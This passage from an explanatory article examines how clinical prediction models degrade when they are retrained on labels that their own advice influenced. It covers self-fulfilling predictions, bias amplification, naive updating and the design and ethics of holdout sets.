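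These results also depend on each model being exactly as accurate as its labels. Training can make a model more accurate than its labels by averaging out random errors, as in the particle-physics simulation, or less accurate by repeating an error across a group of similar patients. Sühr and colleagues represent such differences by tilting the 45-degree line. If training removed just a tenth of the label errors each time, the second clinic's model would settle at 81% instead of 67%.

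### Trust and multiple stable points

Doctors may check a model less carefully as they come to trust it. If the catch rate *c* falls as the model becomes more accurate but *d* stays the same, there is still just one stable point. At a stable point, *c*/*d* equals *a*/(1 − *a*). As *a* rises, *c*/*d* falls and *a*/(1 − *a*) rises, so they can be equal only once.

The loop can have several stable points if the spoil rate falls faster than the catch rate as the model improves. Suppose doctors are wary of any model less than 80% accurate, and their catch rate is 50% and their spoil rate is 20%. When the model is at 80% or above, the rates fall to 20% and 2%. A model that starts at 78% would then decline to 71%, while one that starts at 80% would rise to 91%.

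Doctors who rarely learn the true diagnosis may base their trust in the model on how often the recorded diagnoses agree with it. Suppose they check carefully while agreement is below 90% and relax once it reaches that level. On a yes-or-no question, either habit can sustain itself, because careful checking can keep agreement below 90% and relaxed checking can keep it at or above 90%.

| | Careful doctors | Relaxed doctors |
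|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, *c* | 60% | 10% |
| Spoil rate, *d* | 10% | 5% |
| Model accuracy at the stable point | 86% | 67% |
| Agreement with the model at that point | 83% | 93% |

Two clinics could start with the same 80% accurate model and end up with models that differ in accuracy by 19 percentage points, only because one began with careful doctors and the other with relaxed ones. The clinic with the worse model would also record more agreement between its doctors and the model, so the doctors would have no reason to start checking the model's advice.

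### The knapsack experiment

Sühr and colleagues used the knapsack problem to estimate part of a real curve. Participants chose from 18 items with different weights and values, trying to maximize the total value without exceeding a weight limit. The task is hard for people, but a computer can find the best answer, so the researchers could compare every decision with it.

The researchers analysed data from 1,289 of the study's 1,408 participants. Each person had three minutes for each of ten problems. Some worked without advice, and others saw solutions from one of six models, whose solutions averaged from 72% to 92% of the best possible value, depending on the model.

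People who saw the weakest model's solutions achieved 89.4% of the best value, far more than the model's 72%. Those who saw the strongest model's solutions achieved 92.6%, about half a point more than the model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers therefore put the stable point at about 92%, slightly above the 90.9% achieved by a comparable group without advice.

A 20-point improvement in the model raised people's results by only about three points. If this held for models trained on people's answers, even a poor first model would do little lasting harm, since its users' decisions would be good enough to train a much better one.

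The 92% estimate is uncertain. The researchers tested no model above that level, so the curve might cross the line somewhat higher. The result also depends on the measure of quality. When they counted only perfect solutions, people improved on all six models and there was no stable point in the range tested.

Participants could have done even better, because they sometimes submitted the worse solution even though the screen showed the values of both their own and the model's. The loss from this grew as the models improved. People followed better models more often, but when they didn't, their own solution was more likely to be worse. Doctors have a harder task, because they have no such values to compare when choosing between two diagnoses.

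Bonuses made no detectable difference among people who worked without advice. Their average results were between 88.6% and 90.0% whether they earned nothing extra or 2p, 10p or 20p for each percentage point above 70%. The researchers did not vary the bonus among people who saw advice, so bonuses might still make people check advice more carefully.

The main limitation is that the researchers never ran the loop. They trained all six models on optimal solutions, not on participants' answers, and joined the six results with straight lines. A model trained on participants' answers might make the same mistakes people tend to make, and people would probably find those harder to notice. The experiment is good evidence that people can improve on weak advice, but the stable point is a projection.

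### Why strong models are harder to improve

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did not outperform whichever was better alone. To improve the model in a feedback loop, the advised decisions only have to be better than the model's own, so this finding is less discouraging when the model is weaker than its users. When the model is stronger, the average result suggests that their decisions will not improve it.

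One explanation is that people count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's recommendation as independent of their own information, even though both are partly based on the same facts. For example, a doctor might see a worrying blood test and then take the model's warning as further confirmation, although the warning was based on the same test.

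The effect of the advice depends on how much the two sources of information overlap:

- With little overlap, advice helps even this imperfect user, and the combination can be better than either alone.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently strong one improves on both.
- With high overlap, advised decisions are never the best choice. It is better to use the person alone when the AI is weak and the AI alone when it is strong.

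In all three cases, the AI alone eventually performs better than the person using it, unless people learn to use its advice better. Amin and colleagues do not model retraining, but on Sühr and colleagues' graph this would put the curve below the line for very good models. The doctors' advised decisions would then be poor training data, even if the advice still helped the doctors.

Shared mistakes are another obstacle. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that whether people and a model do better together depends on both their accuracy and how their errors are correlated. Current models did not naturally meet the necessary conditions on a range of real forecasting tasks, and prompting them to make different errors from people had little effect.

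Learning the outcome of each case might help people decide when to trust a model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told participants the correct answers. AI explanations were associated with better results than the person or the AI achieved alone when participants received this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. The evidence is tentative because the studies differed in other ways. A clinic that stores its doctors' decisions as the correct answers doesn't give them this feedback.

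Research on models that train on their own output has similarly found that the results depend on the people or programs that check it. In an arithmetic experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million unchecked answers from an earlier model performed worse than the earlier one. Keeping only answers that passed a perfect check nearly doubled its accuracy. Training became worthwhile when the checker scored about 0.6 on a scale from 0.5 (random selection) to 1 (perfect).

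A checker who is good enough to improve the model may still limit how much it improves. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves, for a simple linear model, that retraining on checked output can help at first but eventually pulls the model towards what the checker believes. Unless the checker is perfectly reliable, the early gains level off and may reverse. This resembles the clinic where doctors copy at random and the model ends up at their unaided accuracy.

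### Limits on the growth of bias

A model can become more accurate and more biased at the same time. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studies how much a bias, such as overusing one label, can grow when a model supplies some of the new labels and people supply the rest.

Their main condition, uniform faithfulness, is that a trained model's bias always stays within some distance *δ* of the bias in its training data. They also assume that *δ* does not increase as the dataset grows. If *k* is the share of new labels that come from the model, then

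largest possible increase in bias = *δ*/(1 − *k*)

If a model has extra bias *b* and supplies a share *k* of the new labels, those labels pass on at most *k*·*b* to the next model, and training adds at most *δ*. The bias stops growing when *b* = *k*·*b* + *δ*, so its limit is *δ*/(1 − *k*). That is twice *δ* when the model supplies half the new labels and five times *δ* when it supplies 80%.

Models that always give the most likely answer can have a large *δ*. Suppose two-thirds of the people in a set of indistinguishable photographs are nurses and one-third are doctors. A model that picks the likelier answer labels everyone a nurse. If its labels make up half of the next dataset, the share labeled nurse rises to 83%. A model that answers "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time keeps the share at 67%, though it labels more photographs wrong.

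In a test with images of animals and vehicles, half of which showed dogs, the bias barely grew. After 90 rounds with 80% of new labels coming from the model, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy had risen by 1.6 points because the dataset had grown tenfold. With 50% of new labels coming from the model, the bias grew by only 0.3 points and accuracy rose by 2.4.

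The result was much worse for photographs of activities that the dataset associated mostly with women. People had labelled 70% of the subjects female, but the first model labelled 90% female. After 16 rounds with 80% of new labels coming from the model, the figure was 97%. Labels for activities associated with men shifted further towards male in the same way. The formula's limit of five times the initial 20-point error was not useful here, because it would take the share past 100%.

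The formula can also fail for models that do not meet its conditions. When a small language model completed sentences by searching for the most probable text, the average number of quotation marks in its output rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the predicted limit. When it chose words partly at random, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Deliberately overfitting the version that searched for the most probable text reduced its final average to 0.8, but made its output less coherent and more likely to repeat the training data.

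In these experiments, nobody reviewed the model's labels, which is like doctors copying its answers at random. Doctors could correct a bias if they noticed it, but could make it grow faster if they copied the model mostly on uncertain cases. Diagnostic software often displays only the most likely answer, which is the less stable kind of output.

### When people's own judgement changes

Working with a model can change how people judge new cases, though Taori and Hashimoto assume that people's own labels stay the same. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot showed 50 participants groups of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their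 answers chose it 65% of the time.

Inconsistent labels seem to have caused the amplification. When the researchers trained the network on accurate labels with a three-point bias towards "sad", its bias was also three points. When they added the same bias to random labels, the network classified every group as sad. The faces did not help it predict random labels, so it made the fewest errors by always choosing the slightly more common label.

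A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased network. On each trial, they judged a group of faces before seeing the network's answer, and could then change their own. Before this stage, they had chosen "more sad" 50% of the time. By the last of six blocks, their first answers were "more sad" 61% of the time. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such change.

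An accurate algorithm, by contrast, improved people's judgments. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated the percentage of moving dots going right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when they worked with an algorithm that was always correct. A biased algorithm shifted their own estimates by about two points in the direction of its bias. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but both had influenced them about equally.

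If the same thing happens to doctors, the model no longer returns to a fixed level set by their unaided accuracy, *h*, because *h* changes too. Suppose doctors are right for 85% of patients on their own, and copy the advice of a 75% accurate model for a random half of patients. If their own judgement doesn't change, retraining brings the model up towards 85%. If their unaided accuracy also moves a tenth of the way towards the model's with each version, both settle at about 83%. If the model started at 95% instead, both would settle at about 87%.

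Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the changed judgements or test how long the change lasted. Their participants made quick judgements about faces and dots, tasks for which they had no professional training. Experienced doctors may be harder to influence, but they would work with a model for much longer, which could weaken their unaided skill in other ways.

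## When acting on the advice changes the outcome itself

A clinic might try to avoid these problems by recording what happens to each patient instead of what the doctor decides, since a doctor can't copy a death or a readmission from the screen the way they can copy a diagnosis. But the advice can still affect the outcome through treatment, as described earlier, because doctors act on the advice before the outcome is known and their actions change it.

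### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions

Suppose doctors use a model that flags patients who are likely to die within a month. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would die that month if doctors never saw the flags. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100.

In one hospital, the warnings lead to better treatment, which saves 24 of the 80 flagged patients who would have died. In another, doctors take a warning as a sign that treatment is futile and move some patients to palliative care. This causes the deaths of 24 of the 120 flagged patients who would have lived.

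| | Nobody sees the warnings | Treatment saves 24 patients | Palliative care costs 24 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 76 | 124 |
| Share of deaths that the model flagged | 80% | 74% | 84% |
| Share of flagged patients who died | 40% | 28% | 52% |
| Apparent false positive rate | 13% | 16% | 11% |

All three columns show the same model, but it looks most accurate where it did the most harm. In the first hospital, its correct predictions are self-defeating because they prompt treatment that makes them look wrong. In the second, some of its wrong predictions are self-fulfilling.

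Retraining carries these errors into the next model. In the first hospital, 28% of patients with the warning signs now die instead of 40%, so the next model will predict a lower risk for such patients. In the second, 52% die, so the next model will predict an even higher risk. The intensive-care simulations described earlier are examples of the second case.

A self-defeating error tends to correct itself, but it harms patients first. If the next model flags fewer people and doctors stop treating those it no longer flags, more of them die, and a later model can learn from those deaths. A self-fulfilling error can last indefinitely because the hospital never sees how the patients would have done with treatment.

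The effect on measured accuracy can be large. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulates a model that led doctors to treat an extra 16% of patients. The share of bad outcomes that the model appeared to catch was about 40% too low, and the share of its alarms that appeared correct was about 65% too low, although the model had not changed. Ansari and colleagues warn that a hospital might respond by abandoning a model that was saving lives.

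They also show that the share of unflagged patients who turn out to be fine is unaffected if the model influences care only through its alarms. In the example above, it is 780 out of 800 in every column. But this share can't be used to judge whether the alarms are any good.

In real data, too, good care is hard to tell from a failing model. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from 2018 to early 2022. In the last year, readmissions may have been falling relative to the model's predictions. They note that this could mean that care was improving or that the predictions were getting worse.

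### When a higher AUC means harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. The centre decides to reserve it for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

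Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive six months either way. Under the new policy, 20 fewer patients survive six months. The policy also widens the survival gap between the groups, which raises the model's AUC from 0.65 to 0.75 (counting ties as half).

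The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use some scores this way. van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that probably won't help them. In numerical experiments with treatment effects they considered reasonable, they also found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

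A falling AUC is not always a bad sign either. In their simplest setting, a model divides patients into two groups, and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. The meaning of a change in AUC then depends on the old and new treatment policies.

| Treated before | Treated now | If AUC rises, the model has | If AUC falls, the model has |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | High-risk patients only | Done harm | Helped |
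| Everyone | High-risk patients only | Helped | Done harm |
| No one | Low-risk patients only | Helped | Done harm |
| Everyone | Low-risk patients only | Done harm | Helped |

The first row covers the common case of a new warning system that prompts extra treatment. If the treatment works, high-risk patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the AUC falls.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in this setting, a model whose predicted risks are correct both before and after launch has been useless for deciding treatment. If the same predictions are right both times, the patients' risks have not changed, so using the model made no difference to them.

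### Why the next model describes the wrong situation

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) explains the retraining problem in terms of cause and effect. Before a hospital has a model, a patient's characteristics affect the outcome only through the illness and its usual care. Once doctors see the model's scores, the characteristics also affect the outcome in a second way. They determine the score, the score prompts doctors to act, and those actions affect the outcome.

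If *Y* is the outcome and *X* stands for the patient's characteristics, the first model estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome for patients like this one. The second model, trained on later records, estimates E[*Y* | *X*, do(*ρ*₀)], where do(*ρ*₀) means that the hospital has given doctors the first model's scores. Its estimates therefore apply only while doctors are using the first model, and they stop applying when the hospital switches to the second. Liley and colleagues call replacing the model in this way naive updating.

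Suppose a drug makes emergency admissions more likely. The first model detects this, and doctors take high-risk patients off the drug. If the hospital trains the next model on the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions, the drug will seem safer than it is. Similarly, a successful flu vaccination campaign could make the risk of flu look too small to justify vaccination.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) shows why repeated updating may not solve the problem. In its example, a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. Retraining might settle at a score of 30%. That score prompts a milder treatment, which leaves the patient's risk at 30%, so the prediction is correct. But the patient no longer gets the stronger treatment that the untreated risk of 50%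 would justify.

One way to get this result is to assume that doctors give full treatment at a score of 60% and proportionally less below that. Each new score is then 50% minus two-thirds of the previous one. If the first score is 50%, the next four are 17%, 39%, 24% and 34%, and the scores gradually approach 30%.

If doctors instead give full treatment to patients who score above 30% and none to those who score below it, the scores alternate between 50% and 10%, as in the abrupt case of performative prediction. Liley and colleagues prove that repeated updating ends in one of these two patterns when higher scores always lead to more treatment and lower risk.

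Even when the scores settle, they don't necessarily lead to the best use of the available treatment. In one of Liley and colleagues' examples, patients have an average risk of 42.8% under the stable scores, while a different set of scores would reduce it slightly, to 42.3%, at the same cost.

Naive updating can also make a better type of model perform worse. In another of their examples, a crude first model's estimates differed from patients' untreated risk by an average of 12.4 percentage points. A more suitable model was off by 5.6 points when trained on records from before anyone had acted on a score, but by 21.5 points when trained on records from after doctors had acted on the crude model. A hospital might conclude that the new type of model was at fault and keep the old one.

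There is no such problem if nobody acts on the scores, for example when surgeons use one only to tell patients what to expect.

### Simulated retraining in two hospital systems

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated these effects with records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They varied the effective intervention rate from 0 to 75%. This rate is the share of the model's correct alarms that lead doctors to prevent the bad outcome. Each prevented outcome changed a stored label from positive to negative.

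In most of the reported runs, they also assumed that doctors were too relaxed about patients whom the model had correctly cleared, and that 1% of those patients had the bad outcome as a result.

For the first scenario, the researchers divided the Boston records into ten periods. They trained a model to predict death after admission to intensive care, used it in the next period, changed the labels, retrained it and repeated the cycle. After each update, they reset the threshold to catch 90% of deaths, so any decline in performance appeared as more false alarms. With an effective intervention rate of only 5%, one round of retraining left the model with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.82 without any influence from the model. The false positive rate was 73% instead of 56%. Performance roughly levelled off after two or three rounds.

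The second scenario is more worrying for developers who think they have clean data. A hospital already uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury when it develops its first model for predicting death. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so using the kidney model changes the labels for the death model. In the Mount Sinai training data, 404 of 1,074 deaths were linked to kidney injury. Using the kidney model removed 18 of these deaths at an effective intervention rate of 5%, and 185 at 50%.

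| Effective intervention rate | Retrained model: average false positive rate | New model trained after the kidney model: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 37% |
| 5% | 52% | 42% |
| 50% | 59% | 46% |

The new model's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.83 at most. But a hospital may use several models whose predictions are linked to death, and their effects would add up. A developer who checked only whether doctors had already used a mortality model would miss these models.

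In a third scenario, two models ran at once. When doctors acted on one model's prediction, they changed the patient's condition, which could make the other's out of date. If doctors followed 75% of predictions, more than a quarter became invalid. This is a problem for patients even if the hospital never retrains either model.

The published version of the study appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023. After retraining, the mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of negative cases it correctly identifies), according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023).

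Neglect may cause some of the decline at the lowest intervention rate. Suppose 10% of patients die and the model correctly clears half of the survivors. Out of 1,000 patients, successful treatment would then change the labels of four or five, and neglect would change about the same number. The neglected patients had looked safe, so their deaths are hard to predict, and the threshold has to fall a long way to catch them. This would also help explain why raising the effective intervention rate from 5% to 50% did less additional damage than the first 5%.

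### CHARTwatch in Toronto

Researchers at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto have tried to base these assumptions on what doctors actually do. In October 2020, the hospital introduced CHARTwatch, which predicts when patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. Before deciding whether to retrain it, the researchers wanted to know how much the alerts had affected the labels. The results appear in a 2025 poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. Adam also led the earlier intensive-care simulations.

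The researchers followed 100 consecutive alerts, surveying clinicians at the time and later reviewing the patients' charts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30, and disagreed with 34. Those who agreed were more likely to take further action, such as ordering tests or starting treatment.

Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining with effective intervention rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, of which they judged 10% the closest to what they had observed. They found that changed labels reduced the AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but the losses added up. A model that started with an AUC of 0.80 and lost 1% each time would fall to about 0.72 after ten rounds.

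The study uses doctors' real responses and patients' real charts, but the retraining is hypothetical, so it provides better evidence of how much alerts change outcomes than of how a retrained CHARTwatch would perform. Even the 10% rate is uncertain, because a hundred alerts is a small sample, some were probably false alarms, and a chart can't show for certain that a patient would have deteriorated without the alert.

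### Why the two estimates differ

The survey suggests that many alerts change little, because clinicians had either expected them or disagreed with them. But a lower response rate among real doctors than simulated ones can't explain why the Toronto estimate is lower. Vaid and colleagues found that AUC fell 9.5% after one retraining at an effective intervention rate of only 5%, half the Toronto rate.

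The number of changed labels doesn't explain it either. The Toronto model was assumed to flag 70 of every 100 patients who would have had the bad outcome, so preventing the outcome in 10% of those flagged changes seven labels. Vaid and colleagues' model flagged 90 of every 100, so preventing the outcome in 5% of them changes four or five.

Neglect is a more likely explanation. Neglect adds bad outcomes among the patients who seemed safest, and the Toronto poster doesn't list it among the effects the researchers varied. Some of the difference could also be chance, because the 9.5% figure comes from a single round in one hospital's data, and Vaid and colleagues describe the changes in AUC as small compared with those in other measures.

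How much a model's performance appears to fall also depends on the measure. Vaid and colleagues found that false alarms increased much more than the AUC fell. The main Toronto result is given only as a change in AUC, so a loss of less than 2% could still mean noticeably more false alarms for ward staff.

The two studies also differ on what happens over time. Vaid and colleagues' model stopped getting much worse after a few rounds, whereas the Toronto losses accumulated. A hospital planning to retrain every year would want to know which pattern to expect, but neither study had a live model that had been through several updates.

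### Removing alerted patients who had no bad outcome

Before retraining, Colacci and colleagues also tried removing every patient who had an alert but no bad outcome, because the alert might have prevented one. They concluded that this simple remedy may help.

It also removes the model's real false alarms. In the hospital where treatment saved 24 patients, 144 of the 200 flagged patients survived, and 120 of them would have lived anyway. After the removal, the only flagged patients left are the 56 who died.

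| Training data | Share of flagged patients who died |
|---|---|
| Nobody had seen the warnings | 40% |
| All patients, after treatment | 28% |
| After removing flagged patients who survived | 100% |

The remedy replaces an estimate that is too low with one that is far too high. The next model would also have no examples showing that its predecessor's false alarms were false, so it would probably repeat them. The AUC might not reveal these errors, because it measures only how patients are ranked, and flagged patients would still rank highest.

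Vaid and colleagues tried removing from the training data only patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction. This mostly restored the retrained model's area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of performance, but not its specificity. For the new mortality model trained after the kidney model, removal helped to varying degrees when doctors prevented few outcomes and made no noticeable difference when they prevented many. Removal also requires a record of which predictions doctors acted on. Without one, a hospital might have to discard every patient with an alarm, leaving few examples of the patients it is most important for the model to identify.

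They also tried keeping all the patients and adding an input that showed whose doctors had acted on a prediction. The model relied too heavily on this input and performed worse on new patients. Ansari and colleagues suggest that adding treatment to a model can backfire because doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the model may associate treatment with high risk.

The untreated patients are not a fair sample either. Using only their records avoids outcomes altered by treatment but can introduce selection bias, because doctors don't choose whom to treat at random (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025, *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*). In Toronto, the flagged patients whom doctors didn't treat might have been those who looked healthiest at the bedside.

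Researchers can sometimes correct for this by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. But if a hospital treats everyone above a fixed score, it has no untreated patients above that score to reweight. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues conclude that retraining on patients who had a score but no treatment is not enough, and that a hospital must withhold the score from some patients.

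## Holding out unadvised cases

A holdout set is a random sample of cases for which an organisation records a decision or outcome that advice did not influence. Developers also use "holdout" for any data kept out of training, but those cases may still have labels influenced by advice. An organisation can use its unadvised cases to train the next model, to test models, or for both if it splits them. It can collect them in two ways, and the right one depends on whether advice can change only what the expert writes down or also what happens to the person concerned.

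### Two designs

In the first design, the software picks some patients at random and never shows their doctors the model's advice. The doctors diagnose and treat these patients as they would if the hospital had no model.

In the second design, doctors of randomly chosen patients record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, then may revise it. The software locks the first diagnosis and stores it as the label, but treatment follows the revised one, so the patient still benefits from the advice. The students in the knee X-ray experiment worked this way, and answering first did not change their accuracy.

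In their 2022 paper, Adam and colleagues recommended collecting both answers. They thought hospitals could do so only for a random fraction of patients, because asking every time would disrupt doctors' work. Their purpose was different, though. They wanted to compare doctors' opinions with the model's, judge which predictions were reliable, and leave the other cases out of retraining.

The second design is enough when advice affects only the written judgement. In the case of the woman with heart failure, the advice couldn't change the condition she arrived with, but it led her doctor to write "pneumonia" instead of "COPD". Under this design, the doctor records a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so her label is "COPD". That is still wrong, but the mistake is the doctor's own, so training on it doesn't reward the next model for repeating the last one's error.

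If the label is readmission, recording the doctor's first answer doesn't help, because the doctor still sees the advice before treating the patient, and the treatment can affect whether she is readmitted. To learn how often such patients come back without the model's influence, the hospital has to withhold the advice from some patients' doctors until the outcome is known. Those patients' records can be used to estimate E[*Y* | *X*], whereas outcomes still depend on the current model's scores when doctors see the advice after giving a first answer.

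In both designs, model advice can still influence the labels. If the model advised on the woman's previous visit, "pneumonia" may already be in her notes, where the next doctor will read it. A doctor may also act on a kidney-injury model's advice when treating a patient held out from a mortality model. In the second design, a doctor who knows advice is coming may enter a hasty placeholder, which would make the labels worse than genuine unaided judgements.

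### Four ways to keep a risk score up to date

The first design leaves some patients without AI-advised care, so a hospital needs to know whether the benefit to other patients justifies it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues study this for a risk score that guides preventive treatment while patients' underlying risks slowly change. They compare four strategies by total cost, measured against what doctors could achieve if every score exactly matched the patient's risk under ordinary care.

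| Strategy | What the hospital does | How the yearly cost grows with the number of patients, *N* |
|---|---|---|
| No update | Keeps using the original score | At least in proportion to *N* |
| Naive update | Retrains on patients whose doctors saw the score | At least in proportion to *N* |
| Alternative | Uses any other method whose scores stay somewhat wrong however much data it has | At least in proportion to *N* |
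| Holdout | Retrains on randomly chosen patients who had no score | In proportion to *N*^(2/3), if it updates often enough |

More data can't fix the first three options. An old score reflects risks that have since changed, and a naively updated score reflects patients whose doctors had already acted on a score. Each additional patient therefore adds about the same harm. A holdout set avoids this error, but it has three other drawbacks that the hospital has to balance.

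Suppose it retrains *r* times a year and holds out *n* patients each time.

- In a year, *r*·*n* patients go without a score.
- A score trained on *n* patients has a squared error of roughly 1/*n*. About *N* patients receive such scores, which costs roughly *N*/*n*.
- The score becomes outdated between updates, which costs roughly *N*/*r*.

If we ignore the constants, the sum *r*·*n* + *N*/*n* + *N*/*r* is smallest when *r* and *n* both equal *N*^(1/3). Each term is then *N*^(2/3).

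With 1,000 patients a year, the hospital would retrain ten times and hold out ten patients each time, for a total of 100, or 10% of its patients. With a million, it would retrain 100 times and hold out 100 patients each time, for a total of 10,000, or 1%. The population is 1,000 times larger, but the number held out is only 100 times larger. These numbers only illustrate the growth rate, since ten patients are too few to train a medical model.

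The example also shows that larger populations need more frequent updates, which is the main practical limit of the proof. If a hospital retrains on a fixed schedule, the loss from outdated scores grows in proportion to *N* even with a holdout set. The holdout strategy still does best in a large population. The ideal size of the holdout set then grows roughly as √*N*, and the strategy's total loss approaches that of an imaginary "oracle", a developer who can give every patient a score and still learn how a sample of them would have fared without one.

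Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also assume that a score is useful in proportion to its accuracy and that more data steadily reduces its error. If the chosen model type can't represent the true risks, the holdout strategy's cost also grows in proportion to *N*, though they expect it to stay below the other strategies' costs. The proof concerns large populations, so it doesn't show whether a holdout set is worthwhile for a small clinic.

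The "alternative" row would not apply to a method that used detailed treatment records to work out each patient's untreated risk, if the resulting scores were unbiased. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that this is often possible, because a doctor's decision has many causes and even a complete record of treatments doesn't show which treatments the score prompted.

### How many patients to hold out

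For a hospital with a fixed update schedule, the choice comes down to one number. If *N* now stands for all the patients in one update cycle,

total cost = *n*·*u* + (*N* − *n*)·*s*(*n*)

where *u* is the average cost for a patient without a score and *s*(*n*) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on *n* held-out patients. Holding out more patients exposes more people to *u* but lowers *s*(*n*) for everyone else. The improvement gets smaller with each extra patient, so at some point it no longer justifies leaving another person without a score.

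The best size is always larger than the number of patients the model needs to match ordinary care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a size slightly too large over one slightly too small, because the total cost rises no faster than at a steady rate above the best size. Below it, the cost can rise quickly as the size shrinks, because the model becomes inaccurate for everyone. A hospital can estimate *s*(*n*) by training models on samples of different sizes and measuring how their errors shrink, but it also has to judge how much harm a given error does.

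They apply this to ASPRE, a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin makes pre-eclampsia less likely but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors reserve it for women at higher risk. Naively updating the score on these women's outcomes would therefore understate their risk without aspirin.

The example assumes a population of 5 million with about 80,000 pregnancies a year, a score updated every five years, and aspirin for the 10% of women with the highest scores. *N* is therefore about 400,000 pregnancies. The researchers did not have the original patient data, so they estimated the effect of sample size from synthetic data designed to resemble it.

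| Method of estimation | Women held out | Share of pregnancies | Expected cases of pre-eclampsia in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a standard curve for how error shrinks | 10,271 | 2.6% | 8,172 |
| Allows the curve to take other shapes | 13,313 | 3.3% | 8,164 |

The two sizes differ by about 3,000 women, but the expected totals differ by only eight cases, so the exact size evidently matters little near the best value. The first estimate also has a wide 90% confidence interval, from 8,103 to 12,438.

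The paper's figures also allow a rough estimate of the harm to the held-out women. The paper gives two values for the average risk without a score, 2.2% and 2.35%, and its totals imply a risk of about 2.0% with one. Leaving 10,271 women without a score would therefore cause between 16 and 32 extra cases over five years. This range is uncertain because the risks with and without a score come from different studies.

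The hospital wouldn't have to spread the holdout over all five years. According to the theory, it is better to hold out patients shortly before each update, when their risks are closest to those of the women who will use the new score. If the hospital withheld the score from a random half of pregnancies, the holdout would reach 10,271 pregnancies in about three months.

### How many cases a test needs

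Testing a model takes far fewer cases than training one. For a model with accuracy *a* and *n* randomly chosen test cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96·√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. At 80% accuracy, 400 cases give a margin of about ±4 percentage points and 1,600 give about ±2.

Those numbers cover only overall accuracy. If 10% of 400 patients have the disease, only 40 cases are available to measure how well the model detects it. At a detection rate of 80%, the margin of error is about ±12 percentage points. A clinic that cares most about missed disease would need to hold out more patients.

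The margins also assume the labels are correct. In the earlier example, a model that was right for 80% of patients agreed with doctors' unaided judgement only 71% of the time. Holding out more patients would make the 71% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 80%.

Imperfect unadvised labels can still show which of two models is better. The 90% accurate challenger in that example matched 78% of unaided judgements, seven points more than the incumbent. The doctors' own mistakes multiply the true ten-point gap by 2*h* − 1, which is 0.7 when their unaided accuracy, *h*, is 85%. With 400 cases, the margin of error on the seven-point difference is about ±5 points, so the clinic would probably choose correctly. Using labels from doctors who copied the incumbent half the time, it would have chosen the worse model however many cases it used. These results assume that the doctors'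 unaided mistakes are unrelated to either model's.

### Ethical objections

Under the first design, a doctor goes without a tool that could help the patient. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this can be acceptable, mainly in the UK's health service.

Doctors have a duty to act in each patient's interest, which suggests using every score that helps. Chislett and colleagues reply that if every doctor does this, the next version of the score will be less accurate for everyone, so a regulator responsible for the whole population should prefer a random holdout. This is a reasonable argument for a regulator, but the conflict remains because the patients who go without a score are not the ones who benefit from the better model.

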